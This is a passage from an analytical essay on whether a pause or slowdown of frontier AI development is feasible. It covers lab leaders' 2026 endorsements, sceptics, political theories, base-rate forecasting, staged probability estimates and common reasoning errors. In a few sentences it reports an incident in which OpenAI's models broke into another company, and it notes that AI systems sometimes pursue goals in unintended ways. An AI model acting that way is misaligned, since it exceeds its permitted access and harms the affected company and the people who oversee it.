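The only binding limit in the table restricts a rival, not American developers. But the US government also used existing powers to restrict American companies that summer. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of one of its models. Governments can therefore bind a leading lab quickly when they want to. However, these orders only controlled who could use finished models, so the labs could keep training new ones.

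By early December 2026, no country had capped the compute used for frontier training, and the United States and China had not agreed to inspect each other's data centres or slow AI research. In September, Leicht and Singer had listed three requirements: a common definition of pacing among the labs, a way to check compliance, and government support. The labs had no common definition, but outside evaluators and auditors had made some progress on checking compliance. Congress had not enacted the limits on AI self-improvement that Amodei proposed in November.

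### The sceptics

David Sacks, a former Trump official, had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules. On 12 September Sacks warned that slowing down would let China catch up. That night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was either a bid for rules that favoured them or an election-season trick.

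These two criticisms are in tension, because if slowing alone would give China the lead, a lab that declines to do so may simply be prudent. Sacks's dare is still a useful test of whether the labs would make any sacrifice. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. He also postponed the company's stock market listing, and both labs accepted outside evaluators. These steps involved some sacrifice, but they don't show that either lab has slowed its research as a whole.

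Dave Karpf makes a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would abandon them if they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He adds that evaluators working inside Anthropic might hope for a job there, since he sees entry-level salaries advertised at around $400,000. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

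The White House Accord has the same weakness, because companies hire their own auditors and no law penalises a bad audit. Evaluators could still reveal facts that a government later acts on. The weakness is therefore a stronger objection to treating the accord as a limit on AI than to supporting it as groundwork for one.

Before the September summit, foreign policy experts advised readers in the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) not to rely on the two leaders to slow AI, but not to rule it out. The incident channel was consistent with both parts of that advice. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes in the state-run *Global Times* were doubtful because they thought that Americans who wanted a slowdown and those who rejected one both aimed to contain China. The chip restrictions imposed in the week of the Shenzhen meeting probably made that view more persuasive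 in Beijing.

### Which theory fits?

Kingdon's account fits the timing best. The Hugging Face breach made a familiar worry concrete, and the approaching midterm elections gave politicians a reason to respond. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites two other factors, an Anthropic report on attempts to use its models for biological weapons research and the growing number of people who had seen what AI could do.

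Proposals were ready too. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had described a scheme in which a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work, and other developers would do the same, until they had adequate safeguards. In August, the labs did something like the first half of this scheme but not the second. The White House chose from the milder proposals, as Kingdon's account would lead us to expect when the politicians in charge oppose the stronger ones.

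Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits the jump in attention, but policy has not yet jumped. Before July, the main argument in Washington was that America must beat China, and the labs largely accepted it. Their leaders then publicly questioned the speed of the race, and the issue spread to state legislators, foreign governments and the UN. Nuclear power lost its political protection through a similar spread to new bodies. That process took years, though, so the lack of a policy jump by December is weak evidence either way.

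Kuran's theory has some support inside the labs. Of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, 267 (24 per cent) did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). This suggests that they feared consequences, and others may have agreed without signing at all. But later signatories seem to have been no more willing to give their names, as they should have been if speaking out had become steadily safer. Deseret News (2026) put the anonymous share at a quarter or more of 1,376 signatures in August, which would mean that at least 77 of the 242 people who signed after the first day were anonymous, nearly a third. The theory also explains little about Musk, who had signed a public call for a six-month pause in 2023, or about Amodei, who says that new evidence changed his mind.

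Granovetter's thresholds explain why agreement spread faster than action. A lab leader could safely endorse pacing after one or two rivals had done so, and the endorsements arrived within hours. Slowing down has a much higher threshold because of the competitive pressure the employees described in their statement. If each of five developers will slow only when the other four have, all the thresholds are 4 and nobody slows, even if all five want to. An agreement that takes effect for everyone on the same day could solve this, but more persuasion doesn't.

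The commercial pressure behind those thresholds remained, and the capital that Amodei had described in 2025 was still an obstacle to restrictions. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September endorsements and that spending on AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP the following year.

### What could a forecaster have known in 2025?

In August 2025 a careful forecaster could have predicted that a serious incident would revive calls for a slowdown, though nobody could have known that OpenAI's models would break into another company the following July. The forecaster could have known that AI systems sometimes pursued a goal in ways their developers hadn't intended, and that the labs were giving them more freedom to act. The three companies' conditional promises to stop and the scheme for coordinated pausing were already public.

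Splitting the forecast into cases would have helped. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance to a serious loss of control before the end of 2026. The chance that the leaders of several top labs would endorse slowing down might be 40 per cent after such an incident and 5 per cent otherwise. For a binding international limit on training, the chances might be 3 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

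| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Calculation | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders endorse slowing down | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 | 15.5% |
| Binding international limit on training | 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.005 | 1.25% |

This forecaster would have been mildly surprised by the endorsements and not at all surprised by the lack of a binding limit. A forecaster who had asked only whether "the politics of slowing AI" would change could not have scored the answer, because public statements changed a great deal but the law hardly changed.

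Amodei's podcast remark would have helped identify the obstacles, since he named China and investors, and both were still obstacles in December 2026. But it was a poor guide to how far he himself would move, because he was describing what seemed possible given that month's evidence and incentives, and an incident that changed the evidence could change his answer. Similarly, in Granovetter's square, an observer who knew every person's threshold to within one point could not have predicted whether one person or a hundred would join.

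## How can the evidence be turned into a probability?

Forecasters rarely know how each actor will react, but they can find out how often similar attempts have succeeded. They start with that rate and then adjust it for whatever is different about the new case, because people who start with the details of a plan tend to picture it working.

### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school course on decision-making. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum design, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Even he had ignored this in his own estimate. The team finished eight years later.

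Kahneman called the team's approach the *inside view*, which means judging a case from its own plan and obstacles. The *outside view* means judging it from the results of similar cases. Jewell and Cherp quote Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 conclusion that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both with equal skill.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already suggested a way to combine the two in the late 1970s. The forecaster takes the average for the class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, and judges how closely such intuitions have tracked results in the past, as a correlation r between 0 and 1:

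corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose a diplomat expects an AI treaty to enter into force two years after a government first proposes it. The eight ambitious regimes that entered into force took 10.75 years on average. If r is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 10.75 + 0.3 × (2 − 10.75), or about eight years. This is still optimistic because it leaves out the treaties that never entered into force.

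Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for construction projects. He and his colleagues had found that rail projects cost on average 45 per cent more than forecast. In 2004, consultants used his data to check a plan for a tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost of £255 million. The promoters had added 25 per cent for risk, bringing the total to £320 million. Past rail projects implied that keeping the risk of an overrun to one in five required adding 57 per cent, for a total of £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million, although the plans had changed by then.

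### When no close case has succeeded

Flyvbjerg could draw on dozens of finished railways. No government has ever joined a global halt to a technology like frontier AI, and a base rate of zero would imply that a pause is impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out a less extreme answer in the eighteenth century. If k of n comparable attempts succeeded, his rule puts the chance for the next one at

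(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in ten attempts, the answer is 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every success rate p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after seeing them the forecaster weights each possible p by that amount. The new estimate is the weighted average:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

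where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The starting assumption is generous to radical proposals because the rule gives 50 per cent when there are no cases. An advocate could therefore raise the estimate by insisting that a plan is too novel to compare with anything. One remedy is to start from a broader class. About one in six of the 24 ambitious proposals counted earlier achieved its aim. If a forecaster counts that record as six cases with one success, and then finds ten closer cases with no successes, the estimate becomes 1/16, or about 6 per cent. The forecaster has to judge how many cases the broad class should count as.

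The choice of class can matter more than the formula:

| Reference class | Successes | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 formal proposals; success means achieving the aim | 4 of 24 | 19% |
| The same, if there were 36 failed proposals instead of 12 | 4 of 48 | 10% |
| 24 formal proposals; success means entering into force within three years | 2 of 24 | 12% |
| Plans to freeze or abolish the great powers' main weapons | 0 of 5 | 14% |
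| Years since 1946; success means a global halt to a technology with high military and commercial value | 0 of 80 | 4% over the next three years |

The five failed plans for the great powers' weapons are Russia's 1899 plan, the World Disarmament Conference, the Baruch Plan, Khrushchev's plan and Gorbachev's plan. But the Washington Naval Treaty curbed battleships, the main weapons of 1922. Counting it as a success makes the record one in six and raises the estimate from 14 to 25 per cent. The estimate based on years uses the matching formula for the probability of at least one success in the next m years, m / (n + m + 1), which here is 3/84.

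There is no rule for choosing the right reference class. A forecaster can reasonably report the whole range, from about 4 to 25 per cent, and explain which end fits better. For a pause, the low end fits better because most of the successful cases required much less of the leading powers.

### Feasibility spaces

A single percentage hides that some past cases were much harder than others. Jewell and Cherp keep this information by plotting each case in a feasibility space according to how much changed and in what conditions. They illustrate the method with a study by Vadim Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) of how quickly countries have stopped burning fossil fuels for electricity.

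The analyst first defines the *target case*, such as the fall in Asian coal power that scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C require, and then chooses *reference cases* to compare with it. No worldwide fall of this kind has happened, so Vinichenko's team looked at countries and regions. They found 147 episodes and pledges and kept 43, after excluding declines caused by war or economic collapse and small electricity systems, where closing one plant can make a big difference. A stricter definition would have made the cases more similar to the target but left too few to show a pattern.

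The cases then need a common scale, so the team measured how far a fuel's output fell over ten years as a share of all the electricity supplied. This makes Britain comparable with a continent. One chart plots this fall against the size of the system. Large systems have changed more slowly than small ones, so the area with precedents narrows as size increases. A line around the cases marks where precedents end, and a more detailed version has zones for many, few and no precedents.

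The last step is to place the target on the chart. In about half of the 1.5°C scenarios, coal power in Asia fell faster than in any of the 43 cases. Defenders of those scenarios have to explain what has changed. France, Japan and Sweden cut oil or coal quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, but they were reacting to oil crises, their utilities were often state-owned, and they could build nuclear plants. Cheap solar power might be a new cause of rapid decline. Jewell and Cherp reply that falling costs and government policy also drove past transitions, while opposition and weak institutions slowed them. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to expect a different balance this time.

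They apply the same check to an Australian plan to replace coal with wind and solar power. Its speed has precedents in Britain's coal decline and France's oil decline. But electricity demand was shrinking during the later British decline, and France relied on nuclear power. The Australian plan includes neither, so those precedents are weaker than they look on the chart.

Another of their examples, closer to politics, plots countries by how much they depend on coal and how well their governments function, and draws a line where the estimated chance of pledging to phase out coal reaches 50 per cent. That chart gives a probability directly, which most feasibility spaces don't. In Falling Walls' interview *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* (2026), Jewell says her findings show that change fast enough for 2°C is feasible but change fast enough for 1.5°C is not. A missing precedent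 alone can't support so strong a claim, which also depends on causal evidence, such as the billions that governments have had to spend compensating coal regions.

### Where a pause would sit

For AI agreements, one axis could show how much the leading powers must give up, and the other how easily they can see violations. There are too few cases for a chart with numbers, but a rough grid is possible:

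| What the leading powers had to give up | Violations fairly easy to see | Violations hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Little that they wanted | 1972 missile freeze: kept | Biological Weapons Convention: large-scale cheating |
| Part of a valued capability | Washington Naval Treaty, INF Treaty, New START: mostly kept for a decade or more | No clear case |
| All of a capability they thought decisive | No clear case | Baruch Plan: never agreed |

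A global pause belongs in the bottom row. Better monitoring of data centres would move it left, but a pause would still have no successful precedent. A compute cap set well above current training runs would sit in the middle row, near agreements that worked. The grid therefore suggests lowering a proposal's demands as well as improving inspection.

One change since the Baruch Plan that could help make the bottom row reachable is that the United States and China are closer to parity than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, which removes one old obstacle. A newer one would be a government's fear that its own AI might escape its control, which turned the earlier prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Some lab leaders express this fear, but neither government has yet acted on it. Fear of disaster and concentrated supply were both already present in 1946, so they don't count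 as changes.

### Scoring several constraints

Another method from climate research scores each plan on every kind of obstacle. Elina Brutschin and colleagues (2021) used it to evaluate the scenarios in a UN climate report, with 24 indicators grouped under five headings: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. One economic indicator is the carbon price that a scenario needs, and an institutional one compares the speed of emission cuts with the quality of government. Thresholds divide each indicator into low, medium and high concern, and the scores can be combined by decade and region. The team found that institutions were a main source of concern, although the models behind the scenarios often left them out.

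The method shows when and where a plan is likely to run into trouble, but its total is harder to trust. Jewell and Cherp point out that setting a sensible threshold requires knowing the combined effect of everything that helps or hinders a policy. The carbon price threshold, for instance, reflected damage to the economy but not public resistance to the tax. Analysts also have to score very different options consistently. A related study found that electric vehicles faced public acceptance barriers but solar power did not, which is hard to justify unless someone has measured acceptance the same way for both.

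Adding up the scores creates another problem. Suppose two AI plans each receive four scores from 1 (low concern) to 3 (high concern). One gets 1, 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.5, while the other gets 2 on everything. The first looks better, but if its 3 means that China will refuse to sign, its low scores for cost and technology don't matter. Averaging works when money or effort can offset an obstacle, but if one obstacle can block the whole plan, it is better to multiply the probabilities of passing each stage, since a zero at any stage then makes the overall probability zero.

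A long list of obstacles can also make analysts overconfident. Jewell and Cherp cite psychological research in which people thought an outcome more likely when it was described in more detail, even though each added condition can only make it less likely.

### Breaking a pause into stages

To estimate the chance of a ten-year pause, one can multiply the chances of a serious attempt, an agreement, compliance and sufficient duration, each on the assumption that the stages before it have succeeded. All the figures below are invented, though past cases informed two of the central ones:

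| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt: by the end of 2028, the US President offers China a mutual, inspected halt and pursues it | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Agreement: a halt covering every frontier state is in force by the end of 2029 | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Compliance: no state secretly continues on a large scale | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Duration: the halt lasts ten years | 25% | 50% | 75% |
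| Ten-year pause | 0.01% | 0.6% | 6% |

The central figure for agreement is slightly below the 12 per cent estimate for formal proposals that enter into force within three years, because a pause demands so much. The figure for duration is based on the six main arms agreements between leading rivals: the Washington Naval Treaty, the 1972 missile freeze, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty, START and New START. All but the missile freeze, which was only meant to last five years, remained in force for at least ten. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 6/8, or 75 per cent, chance of lasting at least ten years. The central figure for duration is lower because those treaties let both sides keep powerful arsenals, while a pause would leave each side more tempted to restart as chips improve.

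The range from 0.01 to 6 per cent is uncomfortably wide. It overstates the uncertainty if the errors in the four estimates are independent, since the estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. But a common cause, such as much greater fear of AI in both capitals, could raise all four probabilities together, so each estimate must assume that the earlier stages have succeeded. A forecaster who assumes today's governments at every stage will get too low a figure, and splitting the plan into more stages can make this error worse.

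The central column also shows where there is room to improve. Perfect compliance would raise the overall chance only from 0.6 to 1 per cent, whereas guaranteeing an attempt would raise it to 3 per cent. Some work affects more than one stage. If better monitoring tools raised the chances of agreement and compliance to 15 and 75 per cent respectively, the overall chance would almost double, to 1.1 per cent.

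### What would a disaster change?

The 20 per cent estimate for an attempt mixes quite different futures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a disaster with at least a thousand deaths in time to affect the President's decision. Splitting the central estimates might give:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this future | 10% | 90% |
| Serious attempt | 65% | 15% |
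| Agreement, given an attempt | 20% | 5% |
| Compliance and ten-year duration | 30% | 30% |
| Ten-year pause | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Weighting the two futures by their chances gives 0.6 per cent again, but about two-thirds of that now comes from the disaster. A campaign with these beliefs should put much of its effort into texts and inspection methods that governments could adopt in a crisis, even though the crisis probably won't happen.

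The 20 per cent estimate for agreement after a disaster is questionable. After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to share information but did not agree to close reactors. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave a 78 per cent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. "Insufficient" is hard to judge, but the forecasters evidently did not expect a large death toll to lead automatically to adequate policy.

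Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the two futures happens. On Metaculus, eleven forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1 per cent if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5 per cent if it didn't. The condition was met and no treaty followed. The site annulled the 5 per cent forecast, and nobody can know whether it was right. The gap between the forecasts also doesn't show that acting against TikTok makes a treaty less likely, because hostility between the two countries could make action against TikTok more likely and a treaty less likely.

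### How well do people predict politics?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance on many questions and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

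Forecasters did better in later tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency had teams compete to answer hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and gave them short training in probability, including the use of base rates. The team grouped its best 2 per cent together and called them *superforecasters*, and they stayed ahead in later years. But most of the questions closed within a year, and forecasting a ten-year pause means predicting much further ahead.

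Evidence on longer forecasts is mixed. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Nuclear programmes take years and leave visible signs, which may be why specialist knowledge helped. An AI agreement would also need visible preparations, such as inspectors and monitoring equipment, but the decision to seek one could come suddenly.

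Political forecasts about AI also depend on how fast AI improves, which forecasters have underestimated. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given about a 2 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given about 9 per cent.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions. Analysts can now afford a separate forecast for every stage of a plan, whereas hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But a staged estimate needs conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

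Accuracy is hard to measure for rare events, whether the forecaster is a human or a machine. The usual measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If no treaty is signed, a forecast of 5 per cent scores 0.0025 and one of 1 per cent scores 0.0001. Even twenty independent treaty questions would not show reliably which forecast was right. The chance that all twenty treaties fail is 36 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and 82 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance. A good record on elections and wars is therefore only indirect evidence that someone can tell a treaty with a 5 per cent chance from one with a 1 per cent chance.

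### Public forecasts on AI treaties

Several public forecasting questions cover AI agreements. Metaculus combines probabilities submitted by volunteers, while Manifold users trade with play money. The most relevant question is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, and Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes a narrower version. Because the deadlines differ, the last column converts each forecast, p, into the constant yearly chance it implies, 1 − (1 − p)^(1/years).

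| Outcome | Site | Forecast date | Chance | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% | 4% |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 | Metaculus | June 2026 | 5% | 1% |
| US and China are party to any treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 16% | 4% |
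| US and China sign any such treaty before 2030 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 26% | 7% |
| Enforced international moratorium before 2034 | Manifold | March 2026 | 23% | 3% |
| US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | 6% | 7% |

The wording explains some of the spread. An agreement can be less formal than a treaty, so it is more likely even with an earlier deadline. A treaty that only monitors AI development is easier to reach than one that limits it. Signing a treaty is also easier than becoming a party to it, as the test ban showed. Manifold's 23 per cent covers more than a global pause. Its moratorium could come about without China if a coalition adopted it and committed to enforcing it against others, and a strict compute limit would also count.

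The number of forecasters also matters. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* stood at 20 per cent for 2030. Three months later, the 19 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put the chance of a signed treaty at 35 per cent. Part of that gap could come from the difference between signing a treaty and being party to it, or from the opinions of a few participants. Both Manifold markets were very thinly traded, so one user could have moved the price a long way.

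The treaty question with the 5 per cent forecast and the staged estimate both have a deadline of the end of 2029. The invented figures for attempt and agreement imply a 2 per cent chance that a halt will be in force by then, which is reasonable beside a 5 per cent chance of signing a treaty that might impose a weaker limit. None of these questions requires the agreement to work. Multiplying the 5 per cent by the earlier 30 per cent for compliance and duration gives 1.5 per cent, but a treaty with a weaker limit would not be a pause even if the parties complied and it lasted.

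Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5 per cent chance that one of those labs would halt all its largest training runs for safety reasons before 2026. None did, but two paused some training in summer 2026. By 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

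The two Metaculus forecasts from June 2026 predate the Hugging Face breach, the lab leaders' endorsements and both meetings between Trump and Xi. The endorsements and the new dialogue are reasons to raise the forecasts, while the opposition in Congress, the new chip restrictions and six months without negotiations on a limit are reasons to lower them. A forecaster who starts from 5 per cent and moves far in either direction should be able to name the stage that has become more or less likely.

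## Which reasoning errors distort judgements of feasibility?

A forecaster with good base rates can still misjudge a plan, because many errors arise before any calculation, from how people describe the plan or imagine it happening. Some errors make a plan look harder than it is, others make it look easier, and a few can do either. Psychologists have studied several of them in experiments, but seldom in experiments about treaties.

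### Treating "unlikely" as "impossible"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and said he couldn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop. Failing to see a way is a reason to think success unlikely, but not impossible. His later statements show how loosely people use these words. In November he called a pause infeasible, and days later he said the chance of China joining one was "very low" but thought it worth trying.

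Gary McClelland and colleagues (1993) ran an experiment in which people bid for insurance against a 1 per cent chance of losing money. Many bid nothing, as if the loss could not happen, while many others bid several times the expected loss. People therefore exaggerate small chances as well as ignoring them. Asking for a numerical estimate of a strategy's chances exposes both mistakes. Even a 1 in 200 chance means the strategy is possible, so anyone who insists on zero should be able to name the hard constraint that rules it out.

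### Holding today's politics fixed

Another mistake is to infer that a plan will fail in 2029 because today's leaders and voters would reject it. Eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* advises against dismissing extraordinary efforts, because political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

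Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people for a 2013 article. At every age, people reported that their personality and values had changed more in the past ten years than they expected them to change in the next ten. That finding concerns individuals rather than governments, but *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) cites research closer to politics, which suggests that people's picture of public opinion can be decades out of date, especially when opinion has moved recently and the law has not.

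An analyst judging a plan due in three years can list the obstacles and check how much each has changed over the past three years. This comparison doesn't always make the plan look more feasible. Since 2023, lab leaders' public positions have changed a lot, but legal limits on frontier training have hardly changed.

### "It won't make any difference"

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman identified three recurring arguments against reform from the previous two centuries: that a reform will backfire, that it will endanger something valuable, or that it will change nothing. He called the last the *futility* argument. For example, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto held that giving everyone the vote would make no real difference, because a small elite always rules. Hirschman objected that critics tend to declare a reform futile before its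 effects have had time to appear. His evidence was historical, not experimental, and he admitted that reformers have stock arguments too, such as the claim that history is on their side.

Amodei made a futility argument in January when he wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humans had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle when they would build it. In the same essay, he proposed denying chips to authoritarian states to slow them down for a few years, which assumes that the timing can change.

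Recognising a familiar type of argument doesn't refute it. MIRI's estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months is also a futility argument, and a good one because it specifies the length of the delay. Anyone who says a policy only delays the inevitable should say by how long, and what people could do with the time.

### Underestimating how many others agree

People often dismiss a policy because they think the public would never accept it. To test such beliefs about climate policy, Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 American adults in spring 2021 to guess what share of the country supported four policies and what share was worried about climate change. They compared the guesses with national polls by Yale researchers, who had used the same policy descriptions and the same survey company.

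| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% |
| Supports wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On each question, between 79 and 88 per cent of people underestimated support. Democrats also put support below half. Education made little difference. People with doctorates guessed 27 points too low on average, and people who had finished twelve years of school without a diploma guessed 28 points too low. Sparkman and colleagues also cite a study in which many congressional staff underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts. The staff's mistake matters more for feasibility than the public's, because staff advise the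 people who vote on laws.

Some of the gap may come from how people answer surveys. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) discusses a theory that uncertain respondents shift their guesses towards the group sizes they normally expect. Kardosh and Sklar argue that perception and memory also play a part, at least when people overestimate minorities. A shift towards 50 per cent could turn a true figure of 80 into a guess of 60, but not one of 43.

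*Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) found a similar gap in two American samples. Participants underestimated how far into the future their fellow citizens' moral concern extends. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI policy, although it would be cheap to do. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans opposed building AI until people can control it. Pollsters could ask the same people to guess those figures. A large gap would weaken the claim that voters would never accept a limit, though it wouldn't show how much they care.

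### Multiplying many pessimistic stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. He thinks people who reason this way often forget to assume, at each stage, that the earlier ones succeeded. He says they also ignore other routes to the same result and avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, so a long enough list makes any outcome look very unlikely. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

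A similar dispute arose over AI risk. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that disaster could happen in many ways, and Carlsmith later raised his figure to more than 10 per cent. Estimates of the chance of a pause can go wrong in the same way. An estimate that considers only an offer by the American president leaves out the chance that a pause starts with a Chinese proposal, or with a compute cap that governments gradually tighten into a halt.

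An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) suggests that people overrate the chance that every step in a long chain will succeed and, as Yudkowsky fears, underrate the chance that at least one of several routes will work. Participants preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, a 48 per cent chance, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They liked least a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red, although it had the best chance of the three, at 52 per cent. The tendency to overrate long chains is a reason to write down a strategy's stages.

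In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends estimating a plan's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Yudkowsky had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that working through the steps guards against over-optimistic planning.

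*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing many routes to an outcome can also mislead. Ten independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a 40 per cent chance overall, but if each route's true chance is 1 per cent, the overall chance is below 10 per cent. An analyst can guard against both mistakes by estimating the whole outcome directly, then by stages, then by routes, and explaining any large difference between the estimates.

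### From "we must" to "we can"

António Guterres called in November for a global framework on AI risks within a year. His deadline reflected how urgent he thought the problem was, which isn't evidence that governments could act that quickly. The fastest of the twelve regimes examined earlier took about two years to enter into force.

Philosophers often hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Using this principle to argue that governments can stop AI because they ought to is circular, since nobody can establish that duty without first checking whether governments are able to carry it out.

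Wanting an outcome also makes it seem more likely. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2012) offered American football fans up to $50 for correctly predicting the result of a game, and the fans were still too optimistic about their favourite teams. Advocates can check for this bias by removing every statement about the stakes from their case and seeing whether anything left supports their estimate. The danger of AI may affect the estimate, but only by motivating particular decision-makers who believe in it. Lifland thinks that reducing risk to a very low level probably requires a deal with China, but he treats whether China would agree as a separate question and has a plan in case it refuses.

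### Assuming the political will

Scher and Thiergart said that their optimism about verification assumed substantial political will. Dropping that condition and calling the whole plan feasible is a mistake, because people usually disagree about whether governments would be willing.

Determination alone doesn't make a strategy feasible. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that restraint faces significant barriers even when political will is serious. People can underestimate how long a task will take even when they want to finish it and need nobody else's consent. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students on average predicted that they would finish their theses in 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, and took 55.

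It helps to replace "political will" with a list of people and what each would have to accept. A pause would require a president to accept a fall in AI stocks, the Chinese leadership to admit foreign inspectors, and successors in both countries to keep the agreement.

### Mistaking a good story for a likely one

At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since it is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. Yet the typical estimates were 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the suspension. Tversky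 and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy* in their 1983 article.

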